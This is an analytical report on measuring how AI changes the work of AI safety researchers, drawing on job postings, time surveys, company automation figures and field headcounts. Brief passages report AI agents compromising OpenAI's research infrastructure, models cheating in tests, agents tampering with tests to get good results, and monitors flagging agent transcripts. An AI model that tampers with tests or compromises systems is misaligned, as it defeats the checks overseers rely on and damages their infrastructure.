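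The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same in both years, but they may change as employers start to use new words and add new standard paragraphs. If the false positive rate rose to 0.15 in the second year, the corrected share for that year would be 21 per cent, not 27. The coders therefore need a sample from every year. Each sample should include extra postings that the classifier flagged, because a random sample of 200 from the first year would contain only five or six postings with the duty, too few to estimate the true positive rate. The analyst then has to weight the extra postings down to their real share.

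Work Shift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs* (2026) points out that labour market researchers lack public benchmarks for tools that read postings, so there is little to borrow from elsewhere. To test tools that assign job titles to occupations, the toolkit's developers compiled 65,645 pairs of titles and occupation codes from employers' public filings. These pairs test title matching thoroughly, but they cannot show whether a program reads duties correctly. In a field with a few hundred postings a year, two people could read all of them, which would remove the need for a correction, and the classifier would be used only for older postings.

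### Nine million American postings

Wang and colleagues provide the largest recent example of this approach. They started with more than 188 million American postings from January 2021 to June 2025, collected by Lightcast, a company that gathers job advertisements from more than 220,000 websites. They grouped the postings by occupation, industry and seniority, dropped any group with fewer than 20 postings in half a year, and drew 5 per cent at random from the rest, which left 9,373,092 postings. The same cut-off would remove a lot of AI safety work, since an employer such as the AI Security Institute may have fewer than ten postings at once.

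After extracting the tasks, the researchers had a second language model judge whether current AI tools could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task scored 1 if a standard tool was enough, 0.5 if it also needed additional software, and 0 otherwise. A posting's exposure to AI is the average score of its tasks, with tasks linked to specialised skills counted twice. One advertisement for a shop assistant scored 0.07, and one for a consultant who builds web applications scored 0.87.

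Average exposure fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT's release to 0.389 afterwards. The decline was small and uneven. Compared with the 2021 average, exposure was 0.018 lower in the third quarter of 2023, 0.006 lower a year later, and 0.020 lower in the second quarter of 2025.

The researchers then asked whether employers had posted different jobs or had changed the content of similar jobs. If *w* is a group's share of all postings and *E* is its average exposure, the change since 2021 is

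Σ Δ*w* · *E*₀ + Σ *w*₀ · Δ*E* + Σ Δ*w* · Δ*E*,

where Δ means the change and the subscript 0 marks the 2021 value. The first sum is the effect of hiring for different jobs. The second is the effect of changes within jobs of the same kind, and the third arises when both happen together.

The formula also works for the share of postings that mention a particular safety task. Suppose half of all safety postings are for evaluators and half for researchers. Twenty per cent of the evaluator postings mention reviewing agents' transcripts, and none of the researcher postings do, so the overall share is 10 per cent. Three years later, 70 per cent of postings are for evaluators. The task now appears in 40 per cent of these and in 10 per cent of the researcher postings, so the overall share is 31 per cent. Of the 21-point rise, 4 points come from the shift towards evaluators, 15 from changes within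 the two jobs that would have raised the share even without that shift, and 2 from the interaction of the two.

In the American data, from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, hiring for different jobs accounted for 52 per cent of the movement in exposure, changes within jobs for 39.5 per cent, and the combination of the two for 8.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the decline in exposure, but they calculated them from the size of each effect, ignoring its direction. If one effect lowered exposure by 0.01 and another raised it by 0.01, each would have a share of 50 per cent even though exposure had not changed. The percentages are better read as a rough guide to which effect was larger.

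The figures for changes within jobs are the most relevant to task creation but the least well checked. The researchers found that their scores, averaged by occupation, correlate strongly with an earlier index, but they do not report a check against hand-coded postings. A classifier can correctly rank writers above dishwashers and still mismeasure how advertisements for writers changed between 2022 and 2025.

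Even an accurate exposure score would not distinguish adding tasks from removing them. Suppose a posting lists four equally weighted tasks, two of which AI can do, so its exposure is 0.5. Exposure falls to one third if the employer drops one of the two tasks AI can do, and also if the employer keeps all four and adds two that AI cannot do. The first change looks like displacement and the second like reinstatement, so anyone using postings to study AI safety should count added and removed tasks separately.

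Wang and colleagues are careful about attributing the changes to AI. Highly exposed jobs are concentrated in industries such as finance and information, where hiring is sensitive to interest rates. Other economists have also found that postings for these jobs began to fall before ChatGPT was released. The changes in job content were about as large when Wang and colleagues compared jobs only within the same industry. This makes interest rates a less likely explanation for those changes, but the study does not show that AI caused them.

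### Can a count of new titles measure reinstatement?

A much simpler method is to look for new job titles. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (April 2026) names seventeen emerging occupations. Five involve running and overseeing AI agents, and four involve designing how people and agents work together. Another five are for experts who direct AI in their own profession, such as a "Clinical AI Supervisor". The other three are in governance, including "Algorithmic Accountability Manager".

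The evidence that these jobs exist is thin. The paper cites about 1,500 openings for "AI Reviewer" and 1,460 for "AI Workflow Designer" on Indeed, and a 143 per cent annual rise in LinkedIn postings for "AI Engineer". Only "AI Workflow Designer" is among the seventeen titles, although "AI Reviewer" is close to "AI Quality Reviewer". The Indeed figures are for a single point in time, so they cannot show growth. The paper also does not examine what the advertised jobs involve.

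Several of the titles are existing jobs with AI added to the name, such as "AI-Assisted Financial Analyst" and "Change Management Specialist (AI Focus)". Some of these jobs may well include new tasks. The paper describes a senior paralegal who used to spend 70 per cent of her time reviewing documents and now spends it directing an agent. But a count of titles would miss her new work if her employer kept her old title, and it would wrongly include a new title that came with no new work. It would also count OpenAI's role on self-improvement three times.

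The paper does not use the counts to estimate how many new jobs will appear. It starts from about 580,000 administrative, financial and legal workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and assumes that 10 to 30 per cent will lose their positions and that new work will replace 50 to 80 per cent of those. The lowest scenario gives 29,000 to 46,000 new jobs in the Bay Area alone, while the two Indeed counts add up to fewer than 3,000 openings across the United States. The counts don't contradict the estimates, because they cover openings on one day rather than jobs created over several years, but they cannot confirm them either. New titles are mainly useful for deciding which postings to read.

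### A close reading of OpenAI's posting

OpenAI's role on recursive self-improvement is on its Preparedness team, which measures dangerous abilities in the company's models and plans safeguards. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent* described the role in May 2026, when the salary was $295,000 to $445,000. By October the salary was $380,000 to $500,000, and several duties had changed.

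| Area of work | Older text, still on a job site in July 2026 | OpenAI's site, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking how far AI automates OpenAI's technical staff | Yes, with example measures | Yes, without the examples |
| Experiments on how models misbehave | Yes | Yes |
| Ways to verify compliance with safety agreements | Yes | Yes |
| Defences against data poisoning | Yes | No |
| Tools that interpret a model's reasoning from its internal activity | Yes | No |
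| Oversight that still works on models more capable than people | No | Yes |
| Automated searches for severe misbehaviour | No | Yes |
| Testing whether measures of misbehaviour are reliable | No | Yes |
| Finding gaps in the company's safety arguments | No | Yes |

The first duty in the table is to measure task automation inside OpenAI, so that the company can decide how much to invest in alignment and security. The older text suggests combining the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, spending on AI for internal coding, and staff surveys. Task length measures what AI can do, and spending measures how much the company uses it. Only the surveys could show whether people's hours have moved to other work, and only if they include questions about this.

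Measuring how much of a safety or engineering team's work AI has taken over is probably new by the tests for a new task. Before 2023, researchers were already forecasting AI progress and companies were measuring staff productivity, but this duty needs knowledge from both fields. If someone found an earlier document in which an AI company asked for this work, the coder would change the verdict to "expanded". A program might well misclassify the duty, because "automation of technical staff" could match an entry on building automation as easily as one on measuring it.

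The table also shows how little one posting reveals about the amount of work. OpenAI calls its seven areas a subset, and one person is unlikely to work on all of them. A pipeline would record seven safety tasks from this single vacancy, even if the new employee spends most of the year on one of them. Data poisoning's disappearance from the list also doesn't show that AI took over the work or that the company gave it up, because another team may now do it.

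Some of the duties may never become regular work. OpenAI writes that the role depends on anticipating risks "that might exist in the future, but might not exist now", and expects the employee to turn a general aim into a specific project. Such a posting is good evidence that an employer wanted a task done when the posting was published, but weaker evidence that anyone did it. A task dated from a posting should therefore have a provisional date in the task list until a paper, report or employee confirms the work.

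### Entries that are not vacancies

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's careers page had eight entries, and at least four were titled "Expression of Interest" and were not vacancies. *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* invites people who see no suitable listed role to send their details, and the Institute promises to contact them if one arises. A program would easily take it for a job, because it gives a salary range of £65,000 to £145,000 and describes daily work, including building evaluations and checking unusual behaviour such as models that cheat in tests. The Effective Altruism board lists it alongside real vacancies, and the board's full entry describes it as full-time.

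Other organisations do the same. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has an *Expression of Interest* page that gives a location and working hours, like an ordinary vacancy. Such entries can stay online for months, so an analyst who counts everything on a board at each visit will count them repeatedly. They could also inflate growth figures such as LinkedIn's 91 per cent rise in AI safety vacancies, unless LinkedIn excluded them.

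The analyst should leave these entries out of the vacancy count but keep their text. The cyber team's entry is evidence that the Institute considers checking whether models cheat part of the team's work. The entry on controlling future agents lists no duties, but it shows that the Institute is looking for people to prepare for systems more than a year away. The Institute also uses it to ask for ideas outside its current research programme, so the entry may be an early sign of tasks that nobody there does yet.

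### Work that never appears in a posting

Wang and colleagues warn that postings record what employers ask for when they hire. They do not measure the work people then do, or what happens to existing staff. For the illustrative agent team, postings would show at most the five new reviewers. They would not show the three coders who moved to reviewing or the coding work the team lost, because employers don't advertise jobs they no longer need.

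Job postings can also overstate growth. A team that replaces two people who have left will post two vacancies, and the duties listed will look like new demand although the team is no larger. Postings can also miss contract work, including much of the expert evaluation that AI companies buy.

A missing duty is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's October posting doesn't mention writing code, but it asks for someone who can build prototypes quickly, which normally involves code. Employers leave out skills they take for granted, and may do so more often as a skill becomes common. If the share of safety postings that mention writing experiment code fell from 60 to 30 per cent, AI might have taken over the coding, or employers might assume that every applicant can direct an AI tool to do it. The analyst can ask a few employers what they meant, or compare the postings with records of how their staff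 spend their time. Until then, it is safer to record the fall as a possible loss and leave it out of the displacement total.

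## Measuring how researchers spend their time

Unlike job postings, records of how people spend their time can show work disappearing. For example, they would show a coder's time writing code falling from 30 hours a week one year to five the next.

An analyst can collect time records in four ways. In a recall survey, people estimate how they spent a past week or month. In a time diary, they write down what they did in each part of the day while they still remember it. Screen-tracking software monitors activity on a person's computer and sorts it into categories. AI tools also keep usage logs of what staff asked them to do.

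| Method | What it records | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall survey | People's own estimates of time per task | A few minutes per person, once or twice a year | Short or scattered tasks, and whatever people have forgotten |
| Time diary | What people did in each part of the day | Several minutes every day, so some people give up | Weeks outside the diary period |
| Screen tracking | Minutes per activity, as software classifies it | Building the software and getting staff to accept it | Thinking, talking, and the purpose of the work |
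| Usage logs | Requests to AI tools and what the tools produced | Little, if the company already stores the logs | Work without AI, and time spent reading AI's output |

An outside team could run a survey or a diary study across many organisations, but tracking and logs require the employer's cooperation. A small diary study can also check a large survey. If 40 survey respondents estimate that they review agents' work for six hours a week, but their diaries show three, the survey probably overstates reviewing for everyone else too.

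A less demanding form of diary prompts people at random moments to record what they are doing. Four prompts a day for five days would give 2,000 answers from 100 researchers. If 5 per cent of the answers were "reading an agent's transcript", the standard error would be about half a percentage point, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be similar. That is precise enough to detect a task that takes two hours of a 40-hour week.

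### From shares of time to human hours

Most time records give shares, such as 25 per cent of the week on coding. To find out how much human work a task takes, the analyst multiplies the average share by the number of staff:

human hours on a task = average share of time × staff (FTE) × hours in a full-time year.

Suppose a group of safety teams grows from 200 to 400 full-time equivalents in two years, and a full-time year is 1,800 hours.

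| Task (illustrative) | Share before | Hours before | Share after | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | 40% | 144,000 | 25% | 180,000 |
| Reviewing agents' transcripts | 0% | 0 | 10% | 72,000 |
| Everything else | 60% | 216,000 | 65% | 468,000 |
| Total | 100% | 360,000 | 100% | 720,000 |

Coding fell by 15 percentage points as a share of researchers' time, while the total hours spent on it rose by 36,000. Studies should record both measures, because total hours reflect hiring as well as changes in how people work.

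The formula has to use the mean share. If one researcher in a team of ten spends half her week on transcripts and the other nine spend none, the median share is zero, but the mean is 5 per cent, which correctly gives half a full-time job. Part-time staff should count in proportion to their hours.

In a small sample, sampling error can be larger than the change being measured. If only 40 people answer the second survey and their coding shares have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 6 points either way. That is 45,000 hours in the example, more than the whole change in coding hours. Surveying the same people each time reduces this error, because lasting differences between them cancel out.

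### A staff survey and a screen tracker

Chan and colleagues' proposed measures of automation in AI research include a survey and a tracker. In the survey (their metric 6), researchers would state, for each kind of task, how much faster AI makes them and how many hours a week it saves. The suggested categories are coding and debugging, designing and running experiments, literature review, data analysis, writing, and reviewing AI's output. Researchers would also say whether AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher, how their daily tasks have shifted in recent months, and how much they expect AI tools to speed up AI progress over the next six months.

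Surveying researchers about how they spend their time is cheap, and it would allow a comparison between safety staff and, say, the staff who run a model's initial large-scale training. But Chan and colleagues warn that people may overrate AI tools while they are new, then underrate them once they take them for granted. Researchers may also leave out tasks that AI has taken over because they no longer think of them as part of their job, which would seriously distort any measure of displacement.

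They also acknowledge that the survey does not capture new kinds of tasks, such as spending much more time reviewing AI logs. The question about shifting tasks might reveal some of this, and the survey has a category for reviewing AI output. But someone who reads logs to see whether an agent broke its instructions would have to record that work in the same category as ordinary code review. A survey meant to find new tasks needs a space for respondents to describe work that fits no category, and people to check those descriptions against the task list.

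The tracker (metric 8) would use AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. Eight categories cover ordinary research work:

- writing and debugging code
- designing experiments
- running and monitoring them
- analysing results
- reading papers
- designing systems
- setting up infrastructure
- meetings

Another three cover directing coding assistants, reviewing what AI produces, and debugging its behaviour or output. Chan and colleagues would treat a large shift of time from ordinary research to these activities as strong evidence of automation. The shift would be weaker evidence of task creation, because a researcher who directs an assistant may be doing her old coding task with a new tool.

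A tracker also misses thinking away from the desk, and it doesn't measure how tiring the work is. A researcher might spend less time on a task but concentrate harder while checking AI's output. The screen doesn't show whether the work is for safety, so staff would have to label their projects. Privacy is another problem, particularly for people who test models for dangerous abilities, because their screens show material that the company guards closely. Storing only the category and the number of minutes would help.

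Time can also shift for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a change in company priorities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July 2026, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training models. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their workflows. A tracker running that month would probably have recorded people moving from training to infrastructure, although AI had taken over neither kind of work. Measuring several separate weeks each year makes it less likely that one such event will distort the result.

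### Speed, value and saved hours

Between February and April 2026, METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked how much faster they worked with AI, and separately how much more valuable their work had become. Two of the three value questions were how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

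The median answer for speed was 3 times, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median estimate of the gain in value was 1.3 times for March 2025, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

METR had expected speed to be higher, because people use AI for things that would take a long time by hand but matter little. It gives the example of an academic who spends four hours a week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If she works 40 hours, she has done 36 hours of ordinary work plus the equivalent of 120 hours on the website, so she appears to be working 3.9 times as fast, even though the value of her work has hardly changed.

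If the academic were asked how many hours AI saved her that week, as in Chan and colleagues' survey, she could truthfully answer 116. But AI displaced none of those 116 hours, because she would never have spent 120 hours building a website. Only hours that people would otherwise have worked can count as displaced, and answers about saved hours can also include hours they would not have worked.

METR also asked respondents how they divided their working time between activities, the most important question here, but has not published the results. Its data checks suggest that people find the question hard. METR added up the lowest shares consistent with each person's answers and flagged totals of 150 per cent or more. These impossible totals were by far the most common sign of bad data, but METR removed only ten of the original 359 respondents because it required several such signs before dropping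 anyone. An online form that shows a running total and rejects anything above 100 per cent would prevent this error, although the individual answers could still be inaccurate.

The sample is also unusual. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, though many more of its own staff and contacts did. METR paid about 70 per cent of participants. Its staff would count as safety workers under many definitions, because they test AI systems for dangerous abilities. The published occupational groups do not separate safety researchers from other researchers.

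### More output is not a new task

An older survey shows how easily extra output can be mistaken for task creation. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its AI coding tool. Staff reported using Claude in 59 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50 per cent more productive. The most capable models then were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

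Respondents estimated that, on average, 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Multiplying this by the average share of their work that they did with Claude suggests that the extra work was about 16 per cent of all their work. It included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests, and exploratory experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand.

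Most of these tasks existed before AI agents. People built dashboards and wrote documentation in 2022, and would have done more of both if they had had time. Under the classification rules, such work is old, or at most expanded if it used to be rare. A researcher who runs 20 experiments instead of five is producing more, but running an experiment is the same task.

Work on the dashboards could also be miscounted. Some researchers were building them for the first time, and one back-end engineer described making a complex user interface with Claude. Specialists had done these tasks for years, so they were new only to the people now doing them. If researchers' front-end work replaced hours that a specialist would have worked, total human work could even fall. A survey that asks only whether someone has taken on new tasks would count all of this as reinstatement.

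Extra output can still lead to new work for people. If AI agents now run 20 experiments for a researcher, someone may have to check whether an agent tampered with a test to get a good result. Unlike the extra experiments, the hours spent on that check may count as reinstatement.

Anthropic's data don't show how much time moved in this way. For almost every kind of task, staff on average reported spending a little less time and producing much more. But answers on time clustered at the extremes, and some people spent far longer on tasks with Claude than without it. They said they had to clean up its code or needed more time to understand code they had not written. Anthropic could not tell whether people who saved time used it for more engineering, reviewing Claude's output, or something outside work.

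One interviewee estimated that over 70 per cent of their work had become reviewing and revising code rather than writing it. A time survey should measure this kind of change, but a single estimate cannot show how common it is. Anthropic's survey also covered 20 teams in research, product and other areas, and the company did not report results separately for safety staff.

### How far to trust people's estimates

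METR tested such estimates in a randomised trial in early 2025, in which 16 experienced software developers worked on projects they knew well. On average, they overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points. With an error of that size, someone who believes that AI cut a task's time by 20 per cent may have taken 20 per cent longer.

Anthropic argues that the trial may not apply to its staff. In the trial, AI did worse in large, complex projects that depended on unwritten knowledge, which is the kind of work Anthropic's staff said they kept for themselves. This is a reasonable objection to applying the trial's productivity result everywhere, but a less convincing defence of the self-reports. Anthropic's respondents were not anonymous, were judging their employer's product, and had to remember how they had worked a year before, all of which Anthropic lists as limitations. Its best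 supporting evidence is a 67 per cent rise in code changes completed per engineer per day, but that measures output, not how engineers spent their time.

Subtracting 40 points from every later survey would be just as wrong. METR notes that surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do, but says it is hard to tell how much of the difference is exaggeration. One reason is that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most surveys came later, when the tools were better. METR knows of only one study, its own trial, that compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. It expects such trials to become more expensive, because completing tasks without AI will take more and more extra effort.

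In METR's 2026 survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that they know about the trial and have adjusted their answers towards the truth, but they may have adjusted too far or do different work. If knowing about the trial lowers the gains people report, that would be a problem for the comparison between safety teams and other teams that Chan and colleagues propose. Safety researchers are more likely to have read METR's work, so they might report smaller gains even if AI helped them just as much.

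Companies' internal surveys have had more basic faults. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the level of detail in the questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic's published assessments of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had each relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people.

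These doubts mostly concern questions that ask people to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. A question like "How many hours did you spend reading agents' transcripts last week?" only requires them to remember. METR's trial does not show how accurately people answer such questions, though the impossible totals in its survey suggest that the answers are not very accurate either. For measuring tasks, it is safer to ask about actual hours at intervals and calculate the change than to ask people to estimate the change themselves.

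### What the companies measured in 2026

AI companies now also publish figures that do not depend on staff estimates. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company counted work as led by Claude if it was at level 4 of Epoch AI's automation scale, where a person only supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5, full autonomy.

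Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it noted that its own models had made the ratings, so Claude in effect rated its own contribution. The records were also written for other purposes, and a researcher's decision to abandon an idea may leave one line in Slack, or nothing. Having outside researchers rate a sample of the same records would be a useful check, but they could not recover work that nobody wrote down.

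Even perfect ratings would not show how many hours people lost. Suppose the 26 per cent refers to hours that people used to spend. If supervising the AI takes them a quarter of that time, AI has freed 19.5 per cent of their hours. If it takes three quarters, AI has freed 6.5 per cent. The index would be the same in both cases, so it can help locate displacement but cannot measure it.

OpenAI reported the same month that, by mid-August 2026, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This ratio measures how long the agents ran, and an agent's hour can be worth much more or much less than a person's. Some of the agents' work fails, and some would never have been worth a person's time, so the ratio doesn't show how much human work the agents replaced.

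OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's task list. Every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and monitoring training and evaluation runs. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Token counts are a poor guide to how researchers spend their time, because a team could spend an afternoon deciding whether to continue a project without using any tokens.

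OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. OpenAI reports the number of interventions but not how long they took, so the human hours spent on these tasks are unknown. "Researcher" covers anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and the figures do not report safety staff separately.

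The share of code written by AI also doesn't show how much coding work engineers have lost. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its software in May 2026. Suppose an engineer still writes 1,000 lines a week, as she did before, and Claude adds 4,000. Claude's share is 80 per cent, but she has lost no coding work. If Claude instead wrote the 1,000 lines and she wrote none, she would have lost all of it. Researchers would have to ask engineers how they spend their time to know which case is closer to the truth.

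The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. People may be spending more hours on review, but a bottleneck could also form if those hours stayed the same while the amount of code grew.

One advantage of AI tool logs for studying safety work is that a company can divide them by team. In August 2025, Anthropic found that its Alignment & Safety team used 7.5 per cent of its Claude Code sessions to build user interfaces, often to display data, the highest share of any team. But this is a share of the team's AI use, not of its time, and Anthropic's sampling method could show only relative changes. For example, the share of sessions used to build new features rose across the company from 14 to 37 per cent in six months, but the total amount of such work might have grown, stayed level or fallen.

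Time spent in a tool is closer to what an analyst needs, but still ambiguous. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool. A user may read every step the agent takes or do something else until it finishes, so the same number of hours can represent very different amounts of human work.

### What AI can do and what people stop doing

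Anthropic has also developed automated alignment researchers, AI agents that do alignment research themselves. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Whether such systems displace human work depends on what people would have done without them.

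Suppose agents complete an alignment project that would have taken two researchers three months, or about 900 hours. AI has displaced 900 hours if the two researchers had planned to do the project and now work on something else, but none if nobody would have started it. In both cases, people may spend 60 hours choosing the question and checking the agents' results, and those hours count as human work. To tell the cases apart, an analyst needs the team's earlier plans, or time records that show whether people used to work on similar projects.

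One of OpenAI's less prominent findings comes closer to showing real displacement, because it concerns work that people did regularly and now do less. In 2026, researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over these requests. Attendance also declined at sessions where teams helped researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them to concentrate on other improvements. The finding does not include the number of hours that helpers used to spend on this work.

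Interviews at Anthropic in 2025 had suggested the same thing. One employee said that 80 to 90 per cent of their questions now went to Claude rather than colleagues. Researchers who ask colleagues fewer questions may not think of this as a change in their own tasks, so a time survey should include a category for helping colleagues and ask the people who give the help how much time they spend on it.

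Monitoring AI agents shows that a large new activity can create little human work. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out. Each week, a separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. If each took two hours to investigate, they would require 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time jobs. Even at a full day each, they would require only ten people. Staff also have to build and test the monitors, so the true total is higher, but the volume of monitoring is almost no help in estimating it.

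Computing power is also a poor substitute for hours, because it does not measure how safety researchers spend their time. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, in a sample week in July, safety received about 6 per cent of the computing used for AI research and 12 per cent of the computing used for research that AI carried out. These figures are conservative because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. They suggest that safety makes up a larger share of AI-run research than of research overall.

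### A questionnaire for safety researchers

None of these surveys reports hours by task for safety staff. A questionnaire for them could be short, which matters because many of METR's respondents complained of survey fatigue. It should draw its categories from the frozen task list and show each person only the tasks relevant to their role, perhaps 15 at most. The questions could be as follows.

1. How many hours did you work last week, and how many of them were on AI safety?
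2. How did you divide the safety hours among these tasks? (The form shows a running total.) Please describe any work that does not fit.
3. For each task that involved AI, how many of the hours went on giving instructions, checking the results and correcting them?
4. Which tasks have you stopped doing, or cut by more than half, in the past six months? How many hours a week did each take, and who does it now: AI, a colleague, a contractor or nobody?
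5. Which tasks have you started in the past six months? Did anyone in your organisation do them before?
6. Which of last week's tasks would you have left undone if you had had no AI tools?
7. How many hours did people outside your organisation work on your projects last week, for example as paid reviewers?

Question 2 provides the shares of time, and the written descriptions are the main source of possible new tasks. Question 4 catches tasks that people might leave out because they no longer consider them part of their jobs. It also separates displacement from work that a colleague now does, in which case the total amount of human work may be the same. Question 6 asks people to imagine working without AI, but only to identify tasks, not to estimate hours. The website from METR's example would come up in these answers, and the analyst would leave its 116 "saved" hours out of the displacement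 total.

Calendars and project records are a better source than memory for how people divided their time in 2022, so the questionnaire should not ask about it. The survey can instead establish a reliable baseline now and follow the same people every six months, covering a different week each time.

People who leave the field need a final questionnaire, because their answers may be the only record of tasks that AI took over when their jobs ended. Without those answers, the survey will cover only people whose work survived and will underestimate displacement.

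Finally, a random fifth of respondents could keep a diary during the week the survey covers. Suppose respondents report spending 10 per cent of their working time on transcript review, while the diary keepers among them report 12 per cent in the survey but record 8 per cent in their diaries. The analyst could then cut the survey figure by a third, to just under 7 per cent. This assumes that diary keepers misremember in the same way as other respondents, and keeping a diary may itself improve their memory. To limit that effect, half of the diary keepers could take the survey before the diary week, answering about the previous week, and again afterwards. If their estimates change sharply, the diary has probably influenced them, and the correction should use only their earlier answers.

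## Counting the people who work on AI safety

To convert shares of working time into hours, one must multiply them by the number of people in the field. Official statistics have no category for AI safety, so that number has to come from private estimates, and any error in it carries over into the hours. A 2025 count gives 604 full-time equivalents for technical work alone and 1,093 when non-technical work such as policy is included. If reviewing agents' transcripts takes 10 per cent of working time, it comes to about 109,000 hours a year using the lower figure and about 197,000 using the higher one.

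### How the main estimate came about

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety, with around 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's 2022 estimate was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

He began by listing organisations in two spreadsheets, one for each kind of work. Each row gives an organisation's name, founding year, category and estimated FTEs, and the technical list also gives the year of any closure. The entries range from the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff, to researchers who work alone. He estimated the FTEs from each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and what it had published and with whom. He calls the final number "an intuitive guess based on this information".

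Large AI companies required the most guesswork, because their safety staff work among thousands of other people. McAleese looked at their research agendas and publications and counted teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He estimated 40 FTEs for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI.

The six largest technical entries account for 210 of the 604 FTEs at organisations still active in 2025, so errors in them can change the total substantially. If Anthropic's 40 should be 80, the technical total rises by almost 7 per cent, whereas miscounting a three-person research group by one barely changes it.

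The rows also mix very different kinds of work. The technical list includes 20 people at MATS, a training programme for new researchers, and the non-technical list includes 50 at the European AI Office, a regulator. Applying coding shares from a survey of researchers to the whole list would wrongly count regulators as writing experiment code. The categories don't solve this, because each organisation has only one. For example, all 40 people at Anthropic are listed under interpretability, whatever they work on.

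The posted totals are slightly inconsistent. The technical table gives a total of 645 FTEs at 70 organisations, but its rows add up to 629 at 69. The 645 is probably left over from an earlier version, because a reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice and McAleese promised to remove the duplicate. For non-technical work, the text gives 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, while the table has 489 at 45. These gaps are only 2 or 3 per cent, far smaller than the uncertainty in the guesses. Still, someone who compared the 645 in one version with the 604 in another would wrongly record a loss of 41 FTEs.

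### Several growth rates from the same data

The growth rate between two counts three years apart is

annual growth = (later count / earlier count)^(1/3) − 1.

McAleese's two published estimates imply that the number of people doing technical work grew by 26 per cent a year, and that the whole field grew by 40 per cent a year. The curve he fitted to his technical data gives 21 per cent. The two technical figures differ largely because of how he filled in headcounts for earlier years, since he had estimated each organisation's size only for 2025.

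McAleese's 2025 model assumes that every organisation has always had its present size. It therefore counts 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought the model's figure for that year, about 50, was too high and would have guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed and attributed the overestimate to this assumption. His 2022 model assumed instead that an organisation starts with one person and grows steadily to its current size.

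Applying each assumption to the 2025 table shows how much the choice matters.

| Basis for technical staff | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's two published estimates | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| 2025 table, each organisation always at its present size | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| 2025 table, each organisation growing steadily from one person | about 160 | 604 | about 55% |

Neither assumption is realistic. Assuming steady growth gives Anthropic 11 safety staff in 2022 and every organisation founded that year exactly one. As McAleese notes, it also misrepresents organisations that grow quickly and then level off. Assuming constant size leaves out growth within organisations, so the fitted rate of 21 per cent mostly reflects when organisations started. Extending the two lower rows of the table by a year would give between 700 and 940 technical staff in 2026.

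The non-technical figures are even less certain. Growth from 100 to 500 people in three years implies a rate of 71 per cent a year, while McAleese reports about 30 per cent from a straight line fitted to the data. A straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth falls over time. More importantly, 294 of the 489 people in the table work at organisations that already existed in 2022, when he estimated 100 people in total. Either those organisations nearly tripled their staff, or the earlier count missed many of their people. McAleese says he included more organisations in 2025, so at least part of the increase probably comes from better coverage.

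He also cites the number of researchers who use the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, which rose from 45 to over 300. This suggests that the field grew, but researchers choose their own tags, and some may have added this one without changing what they work on.

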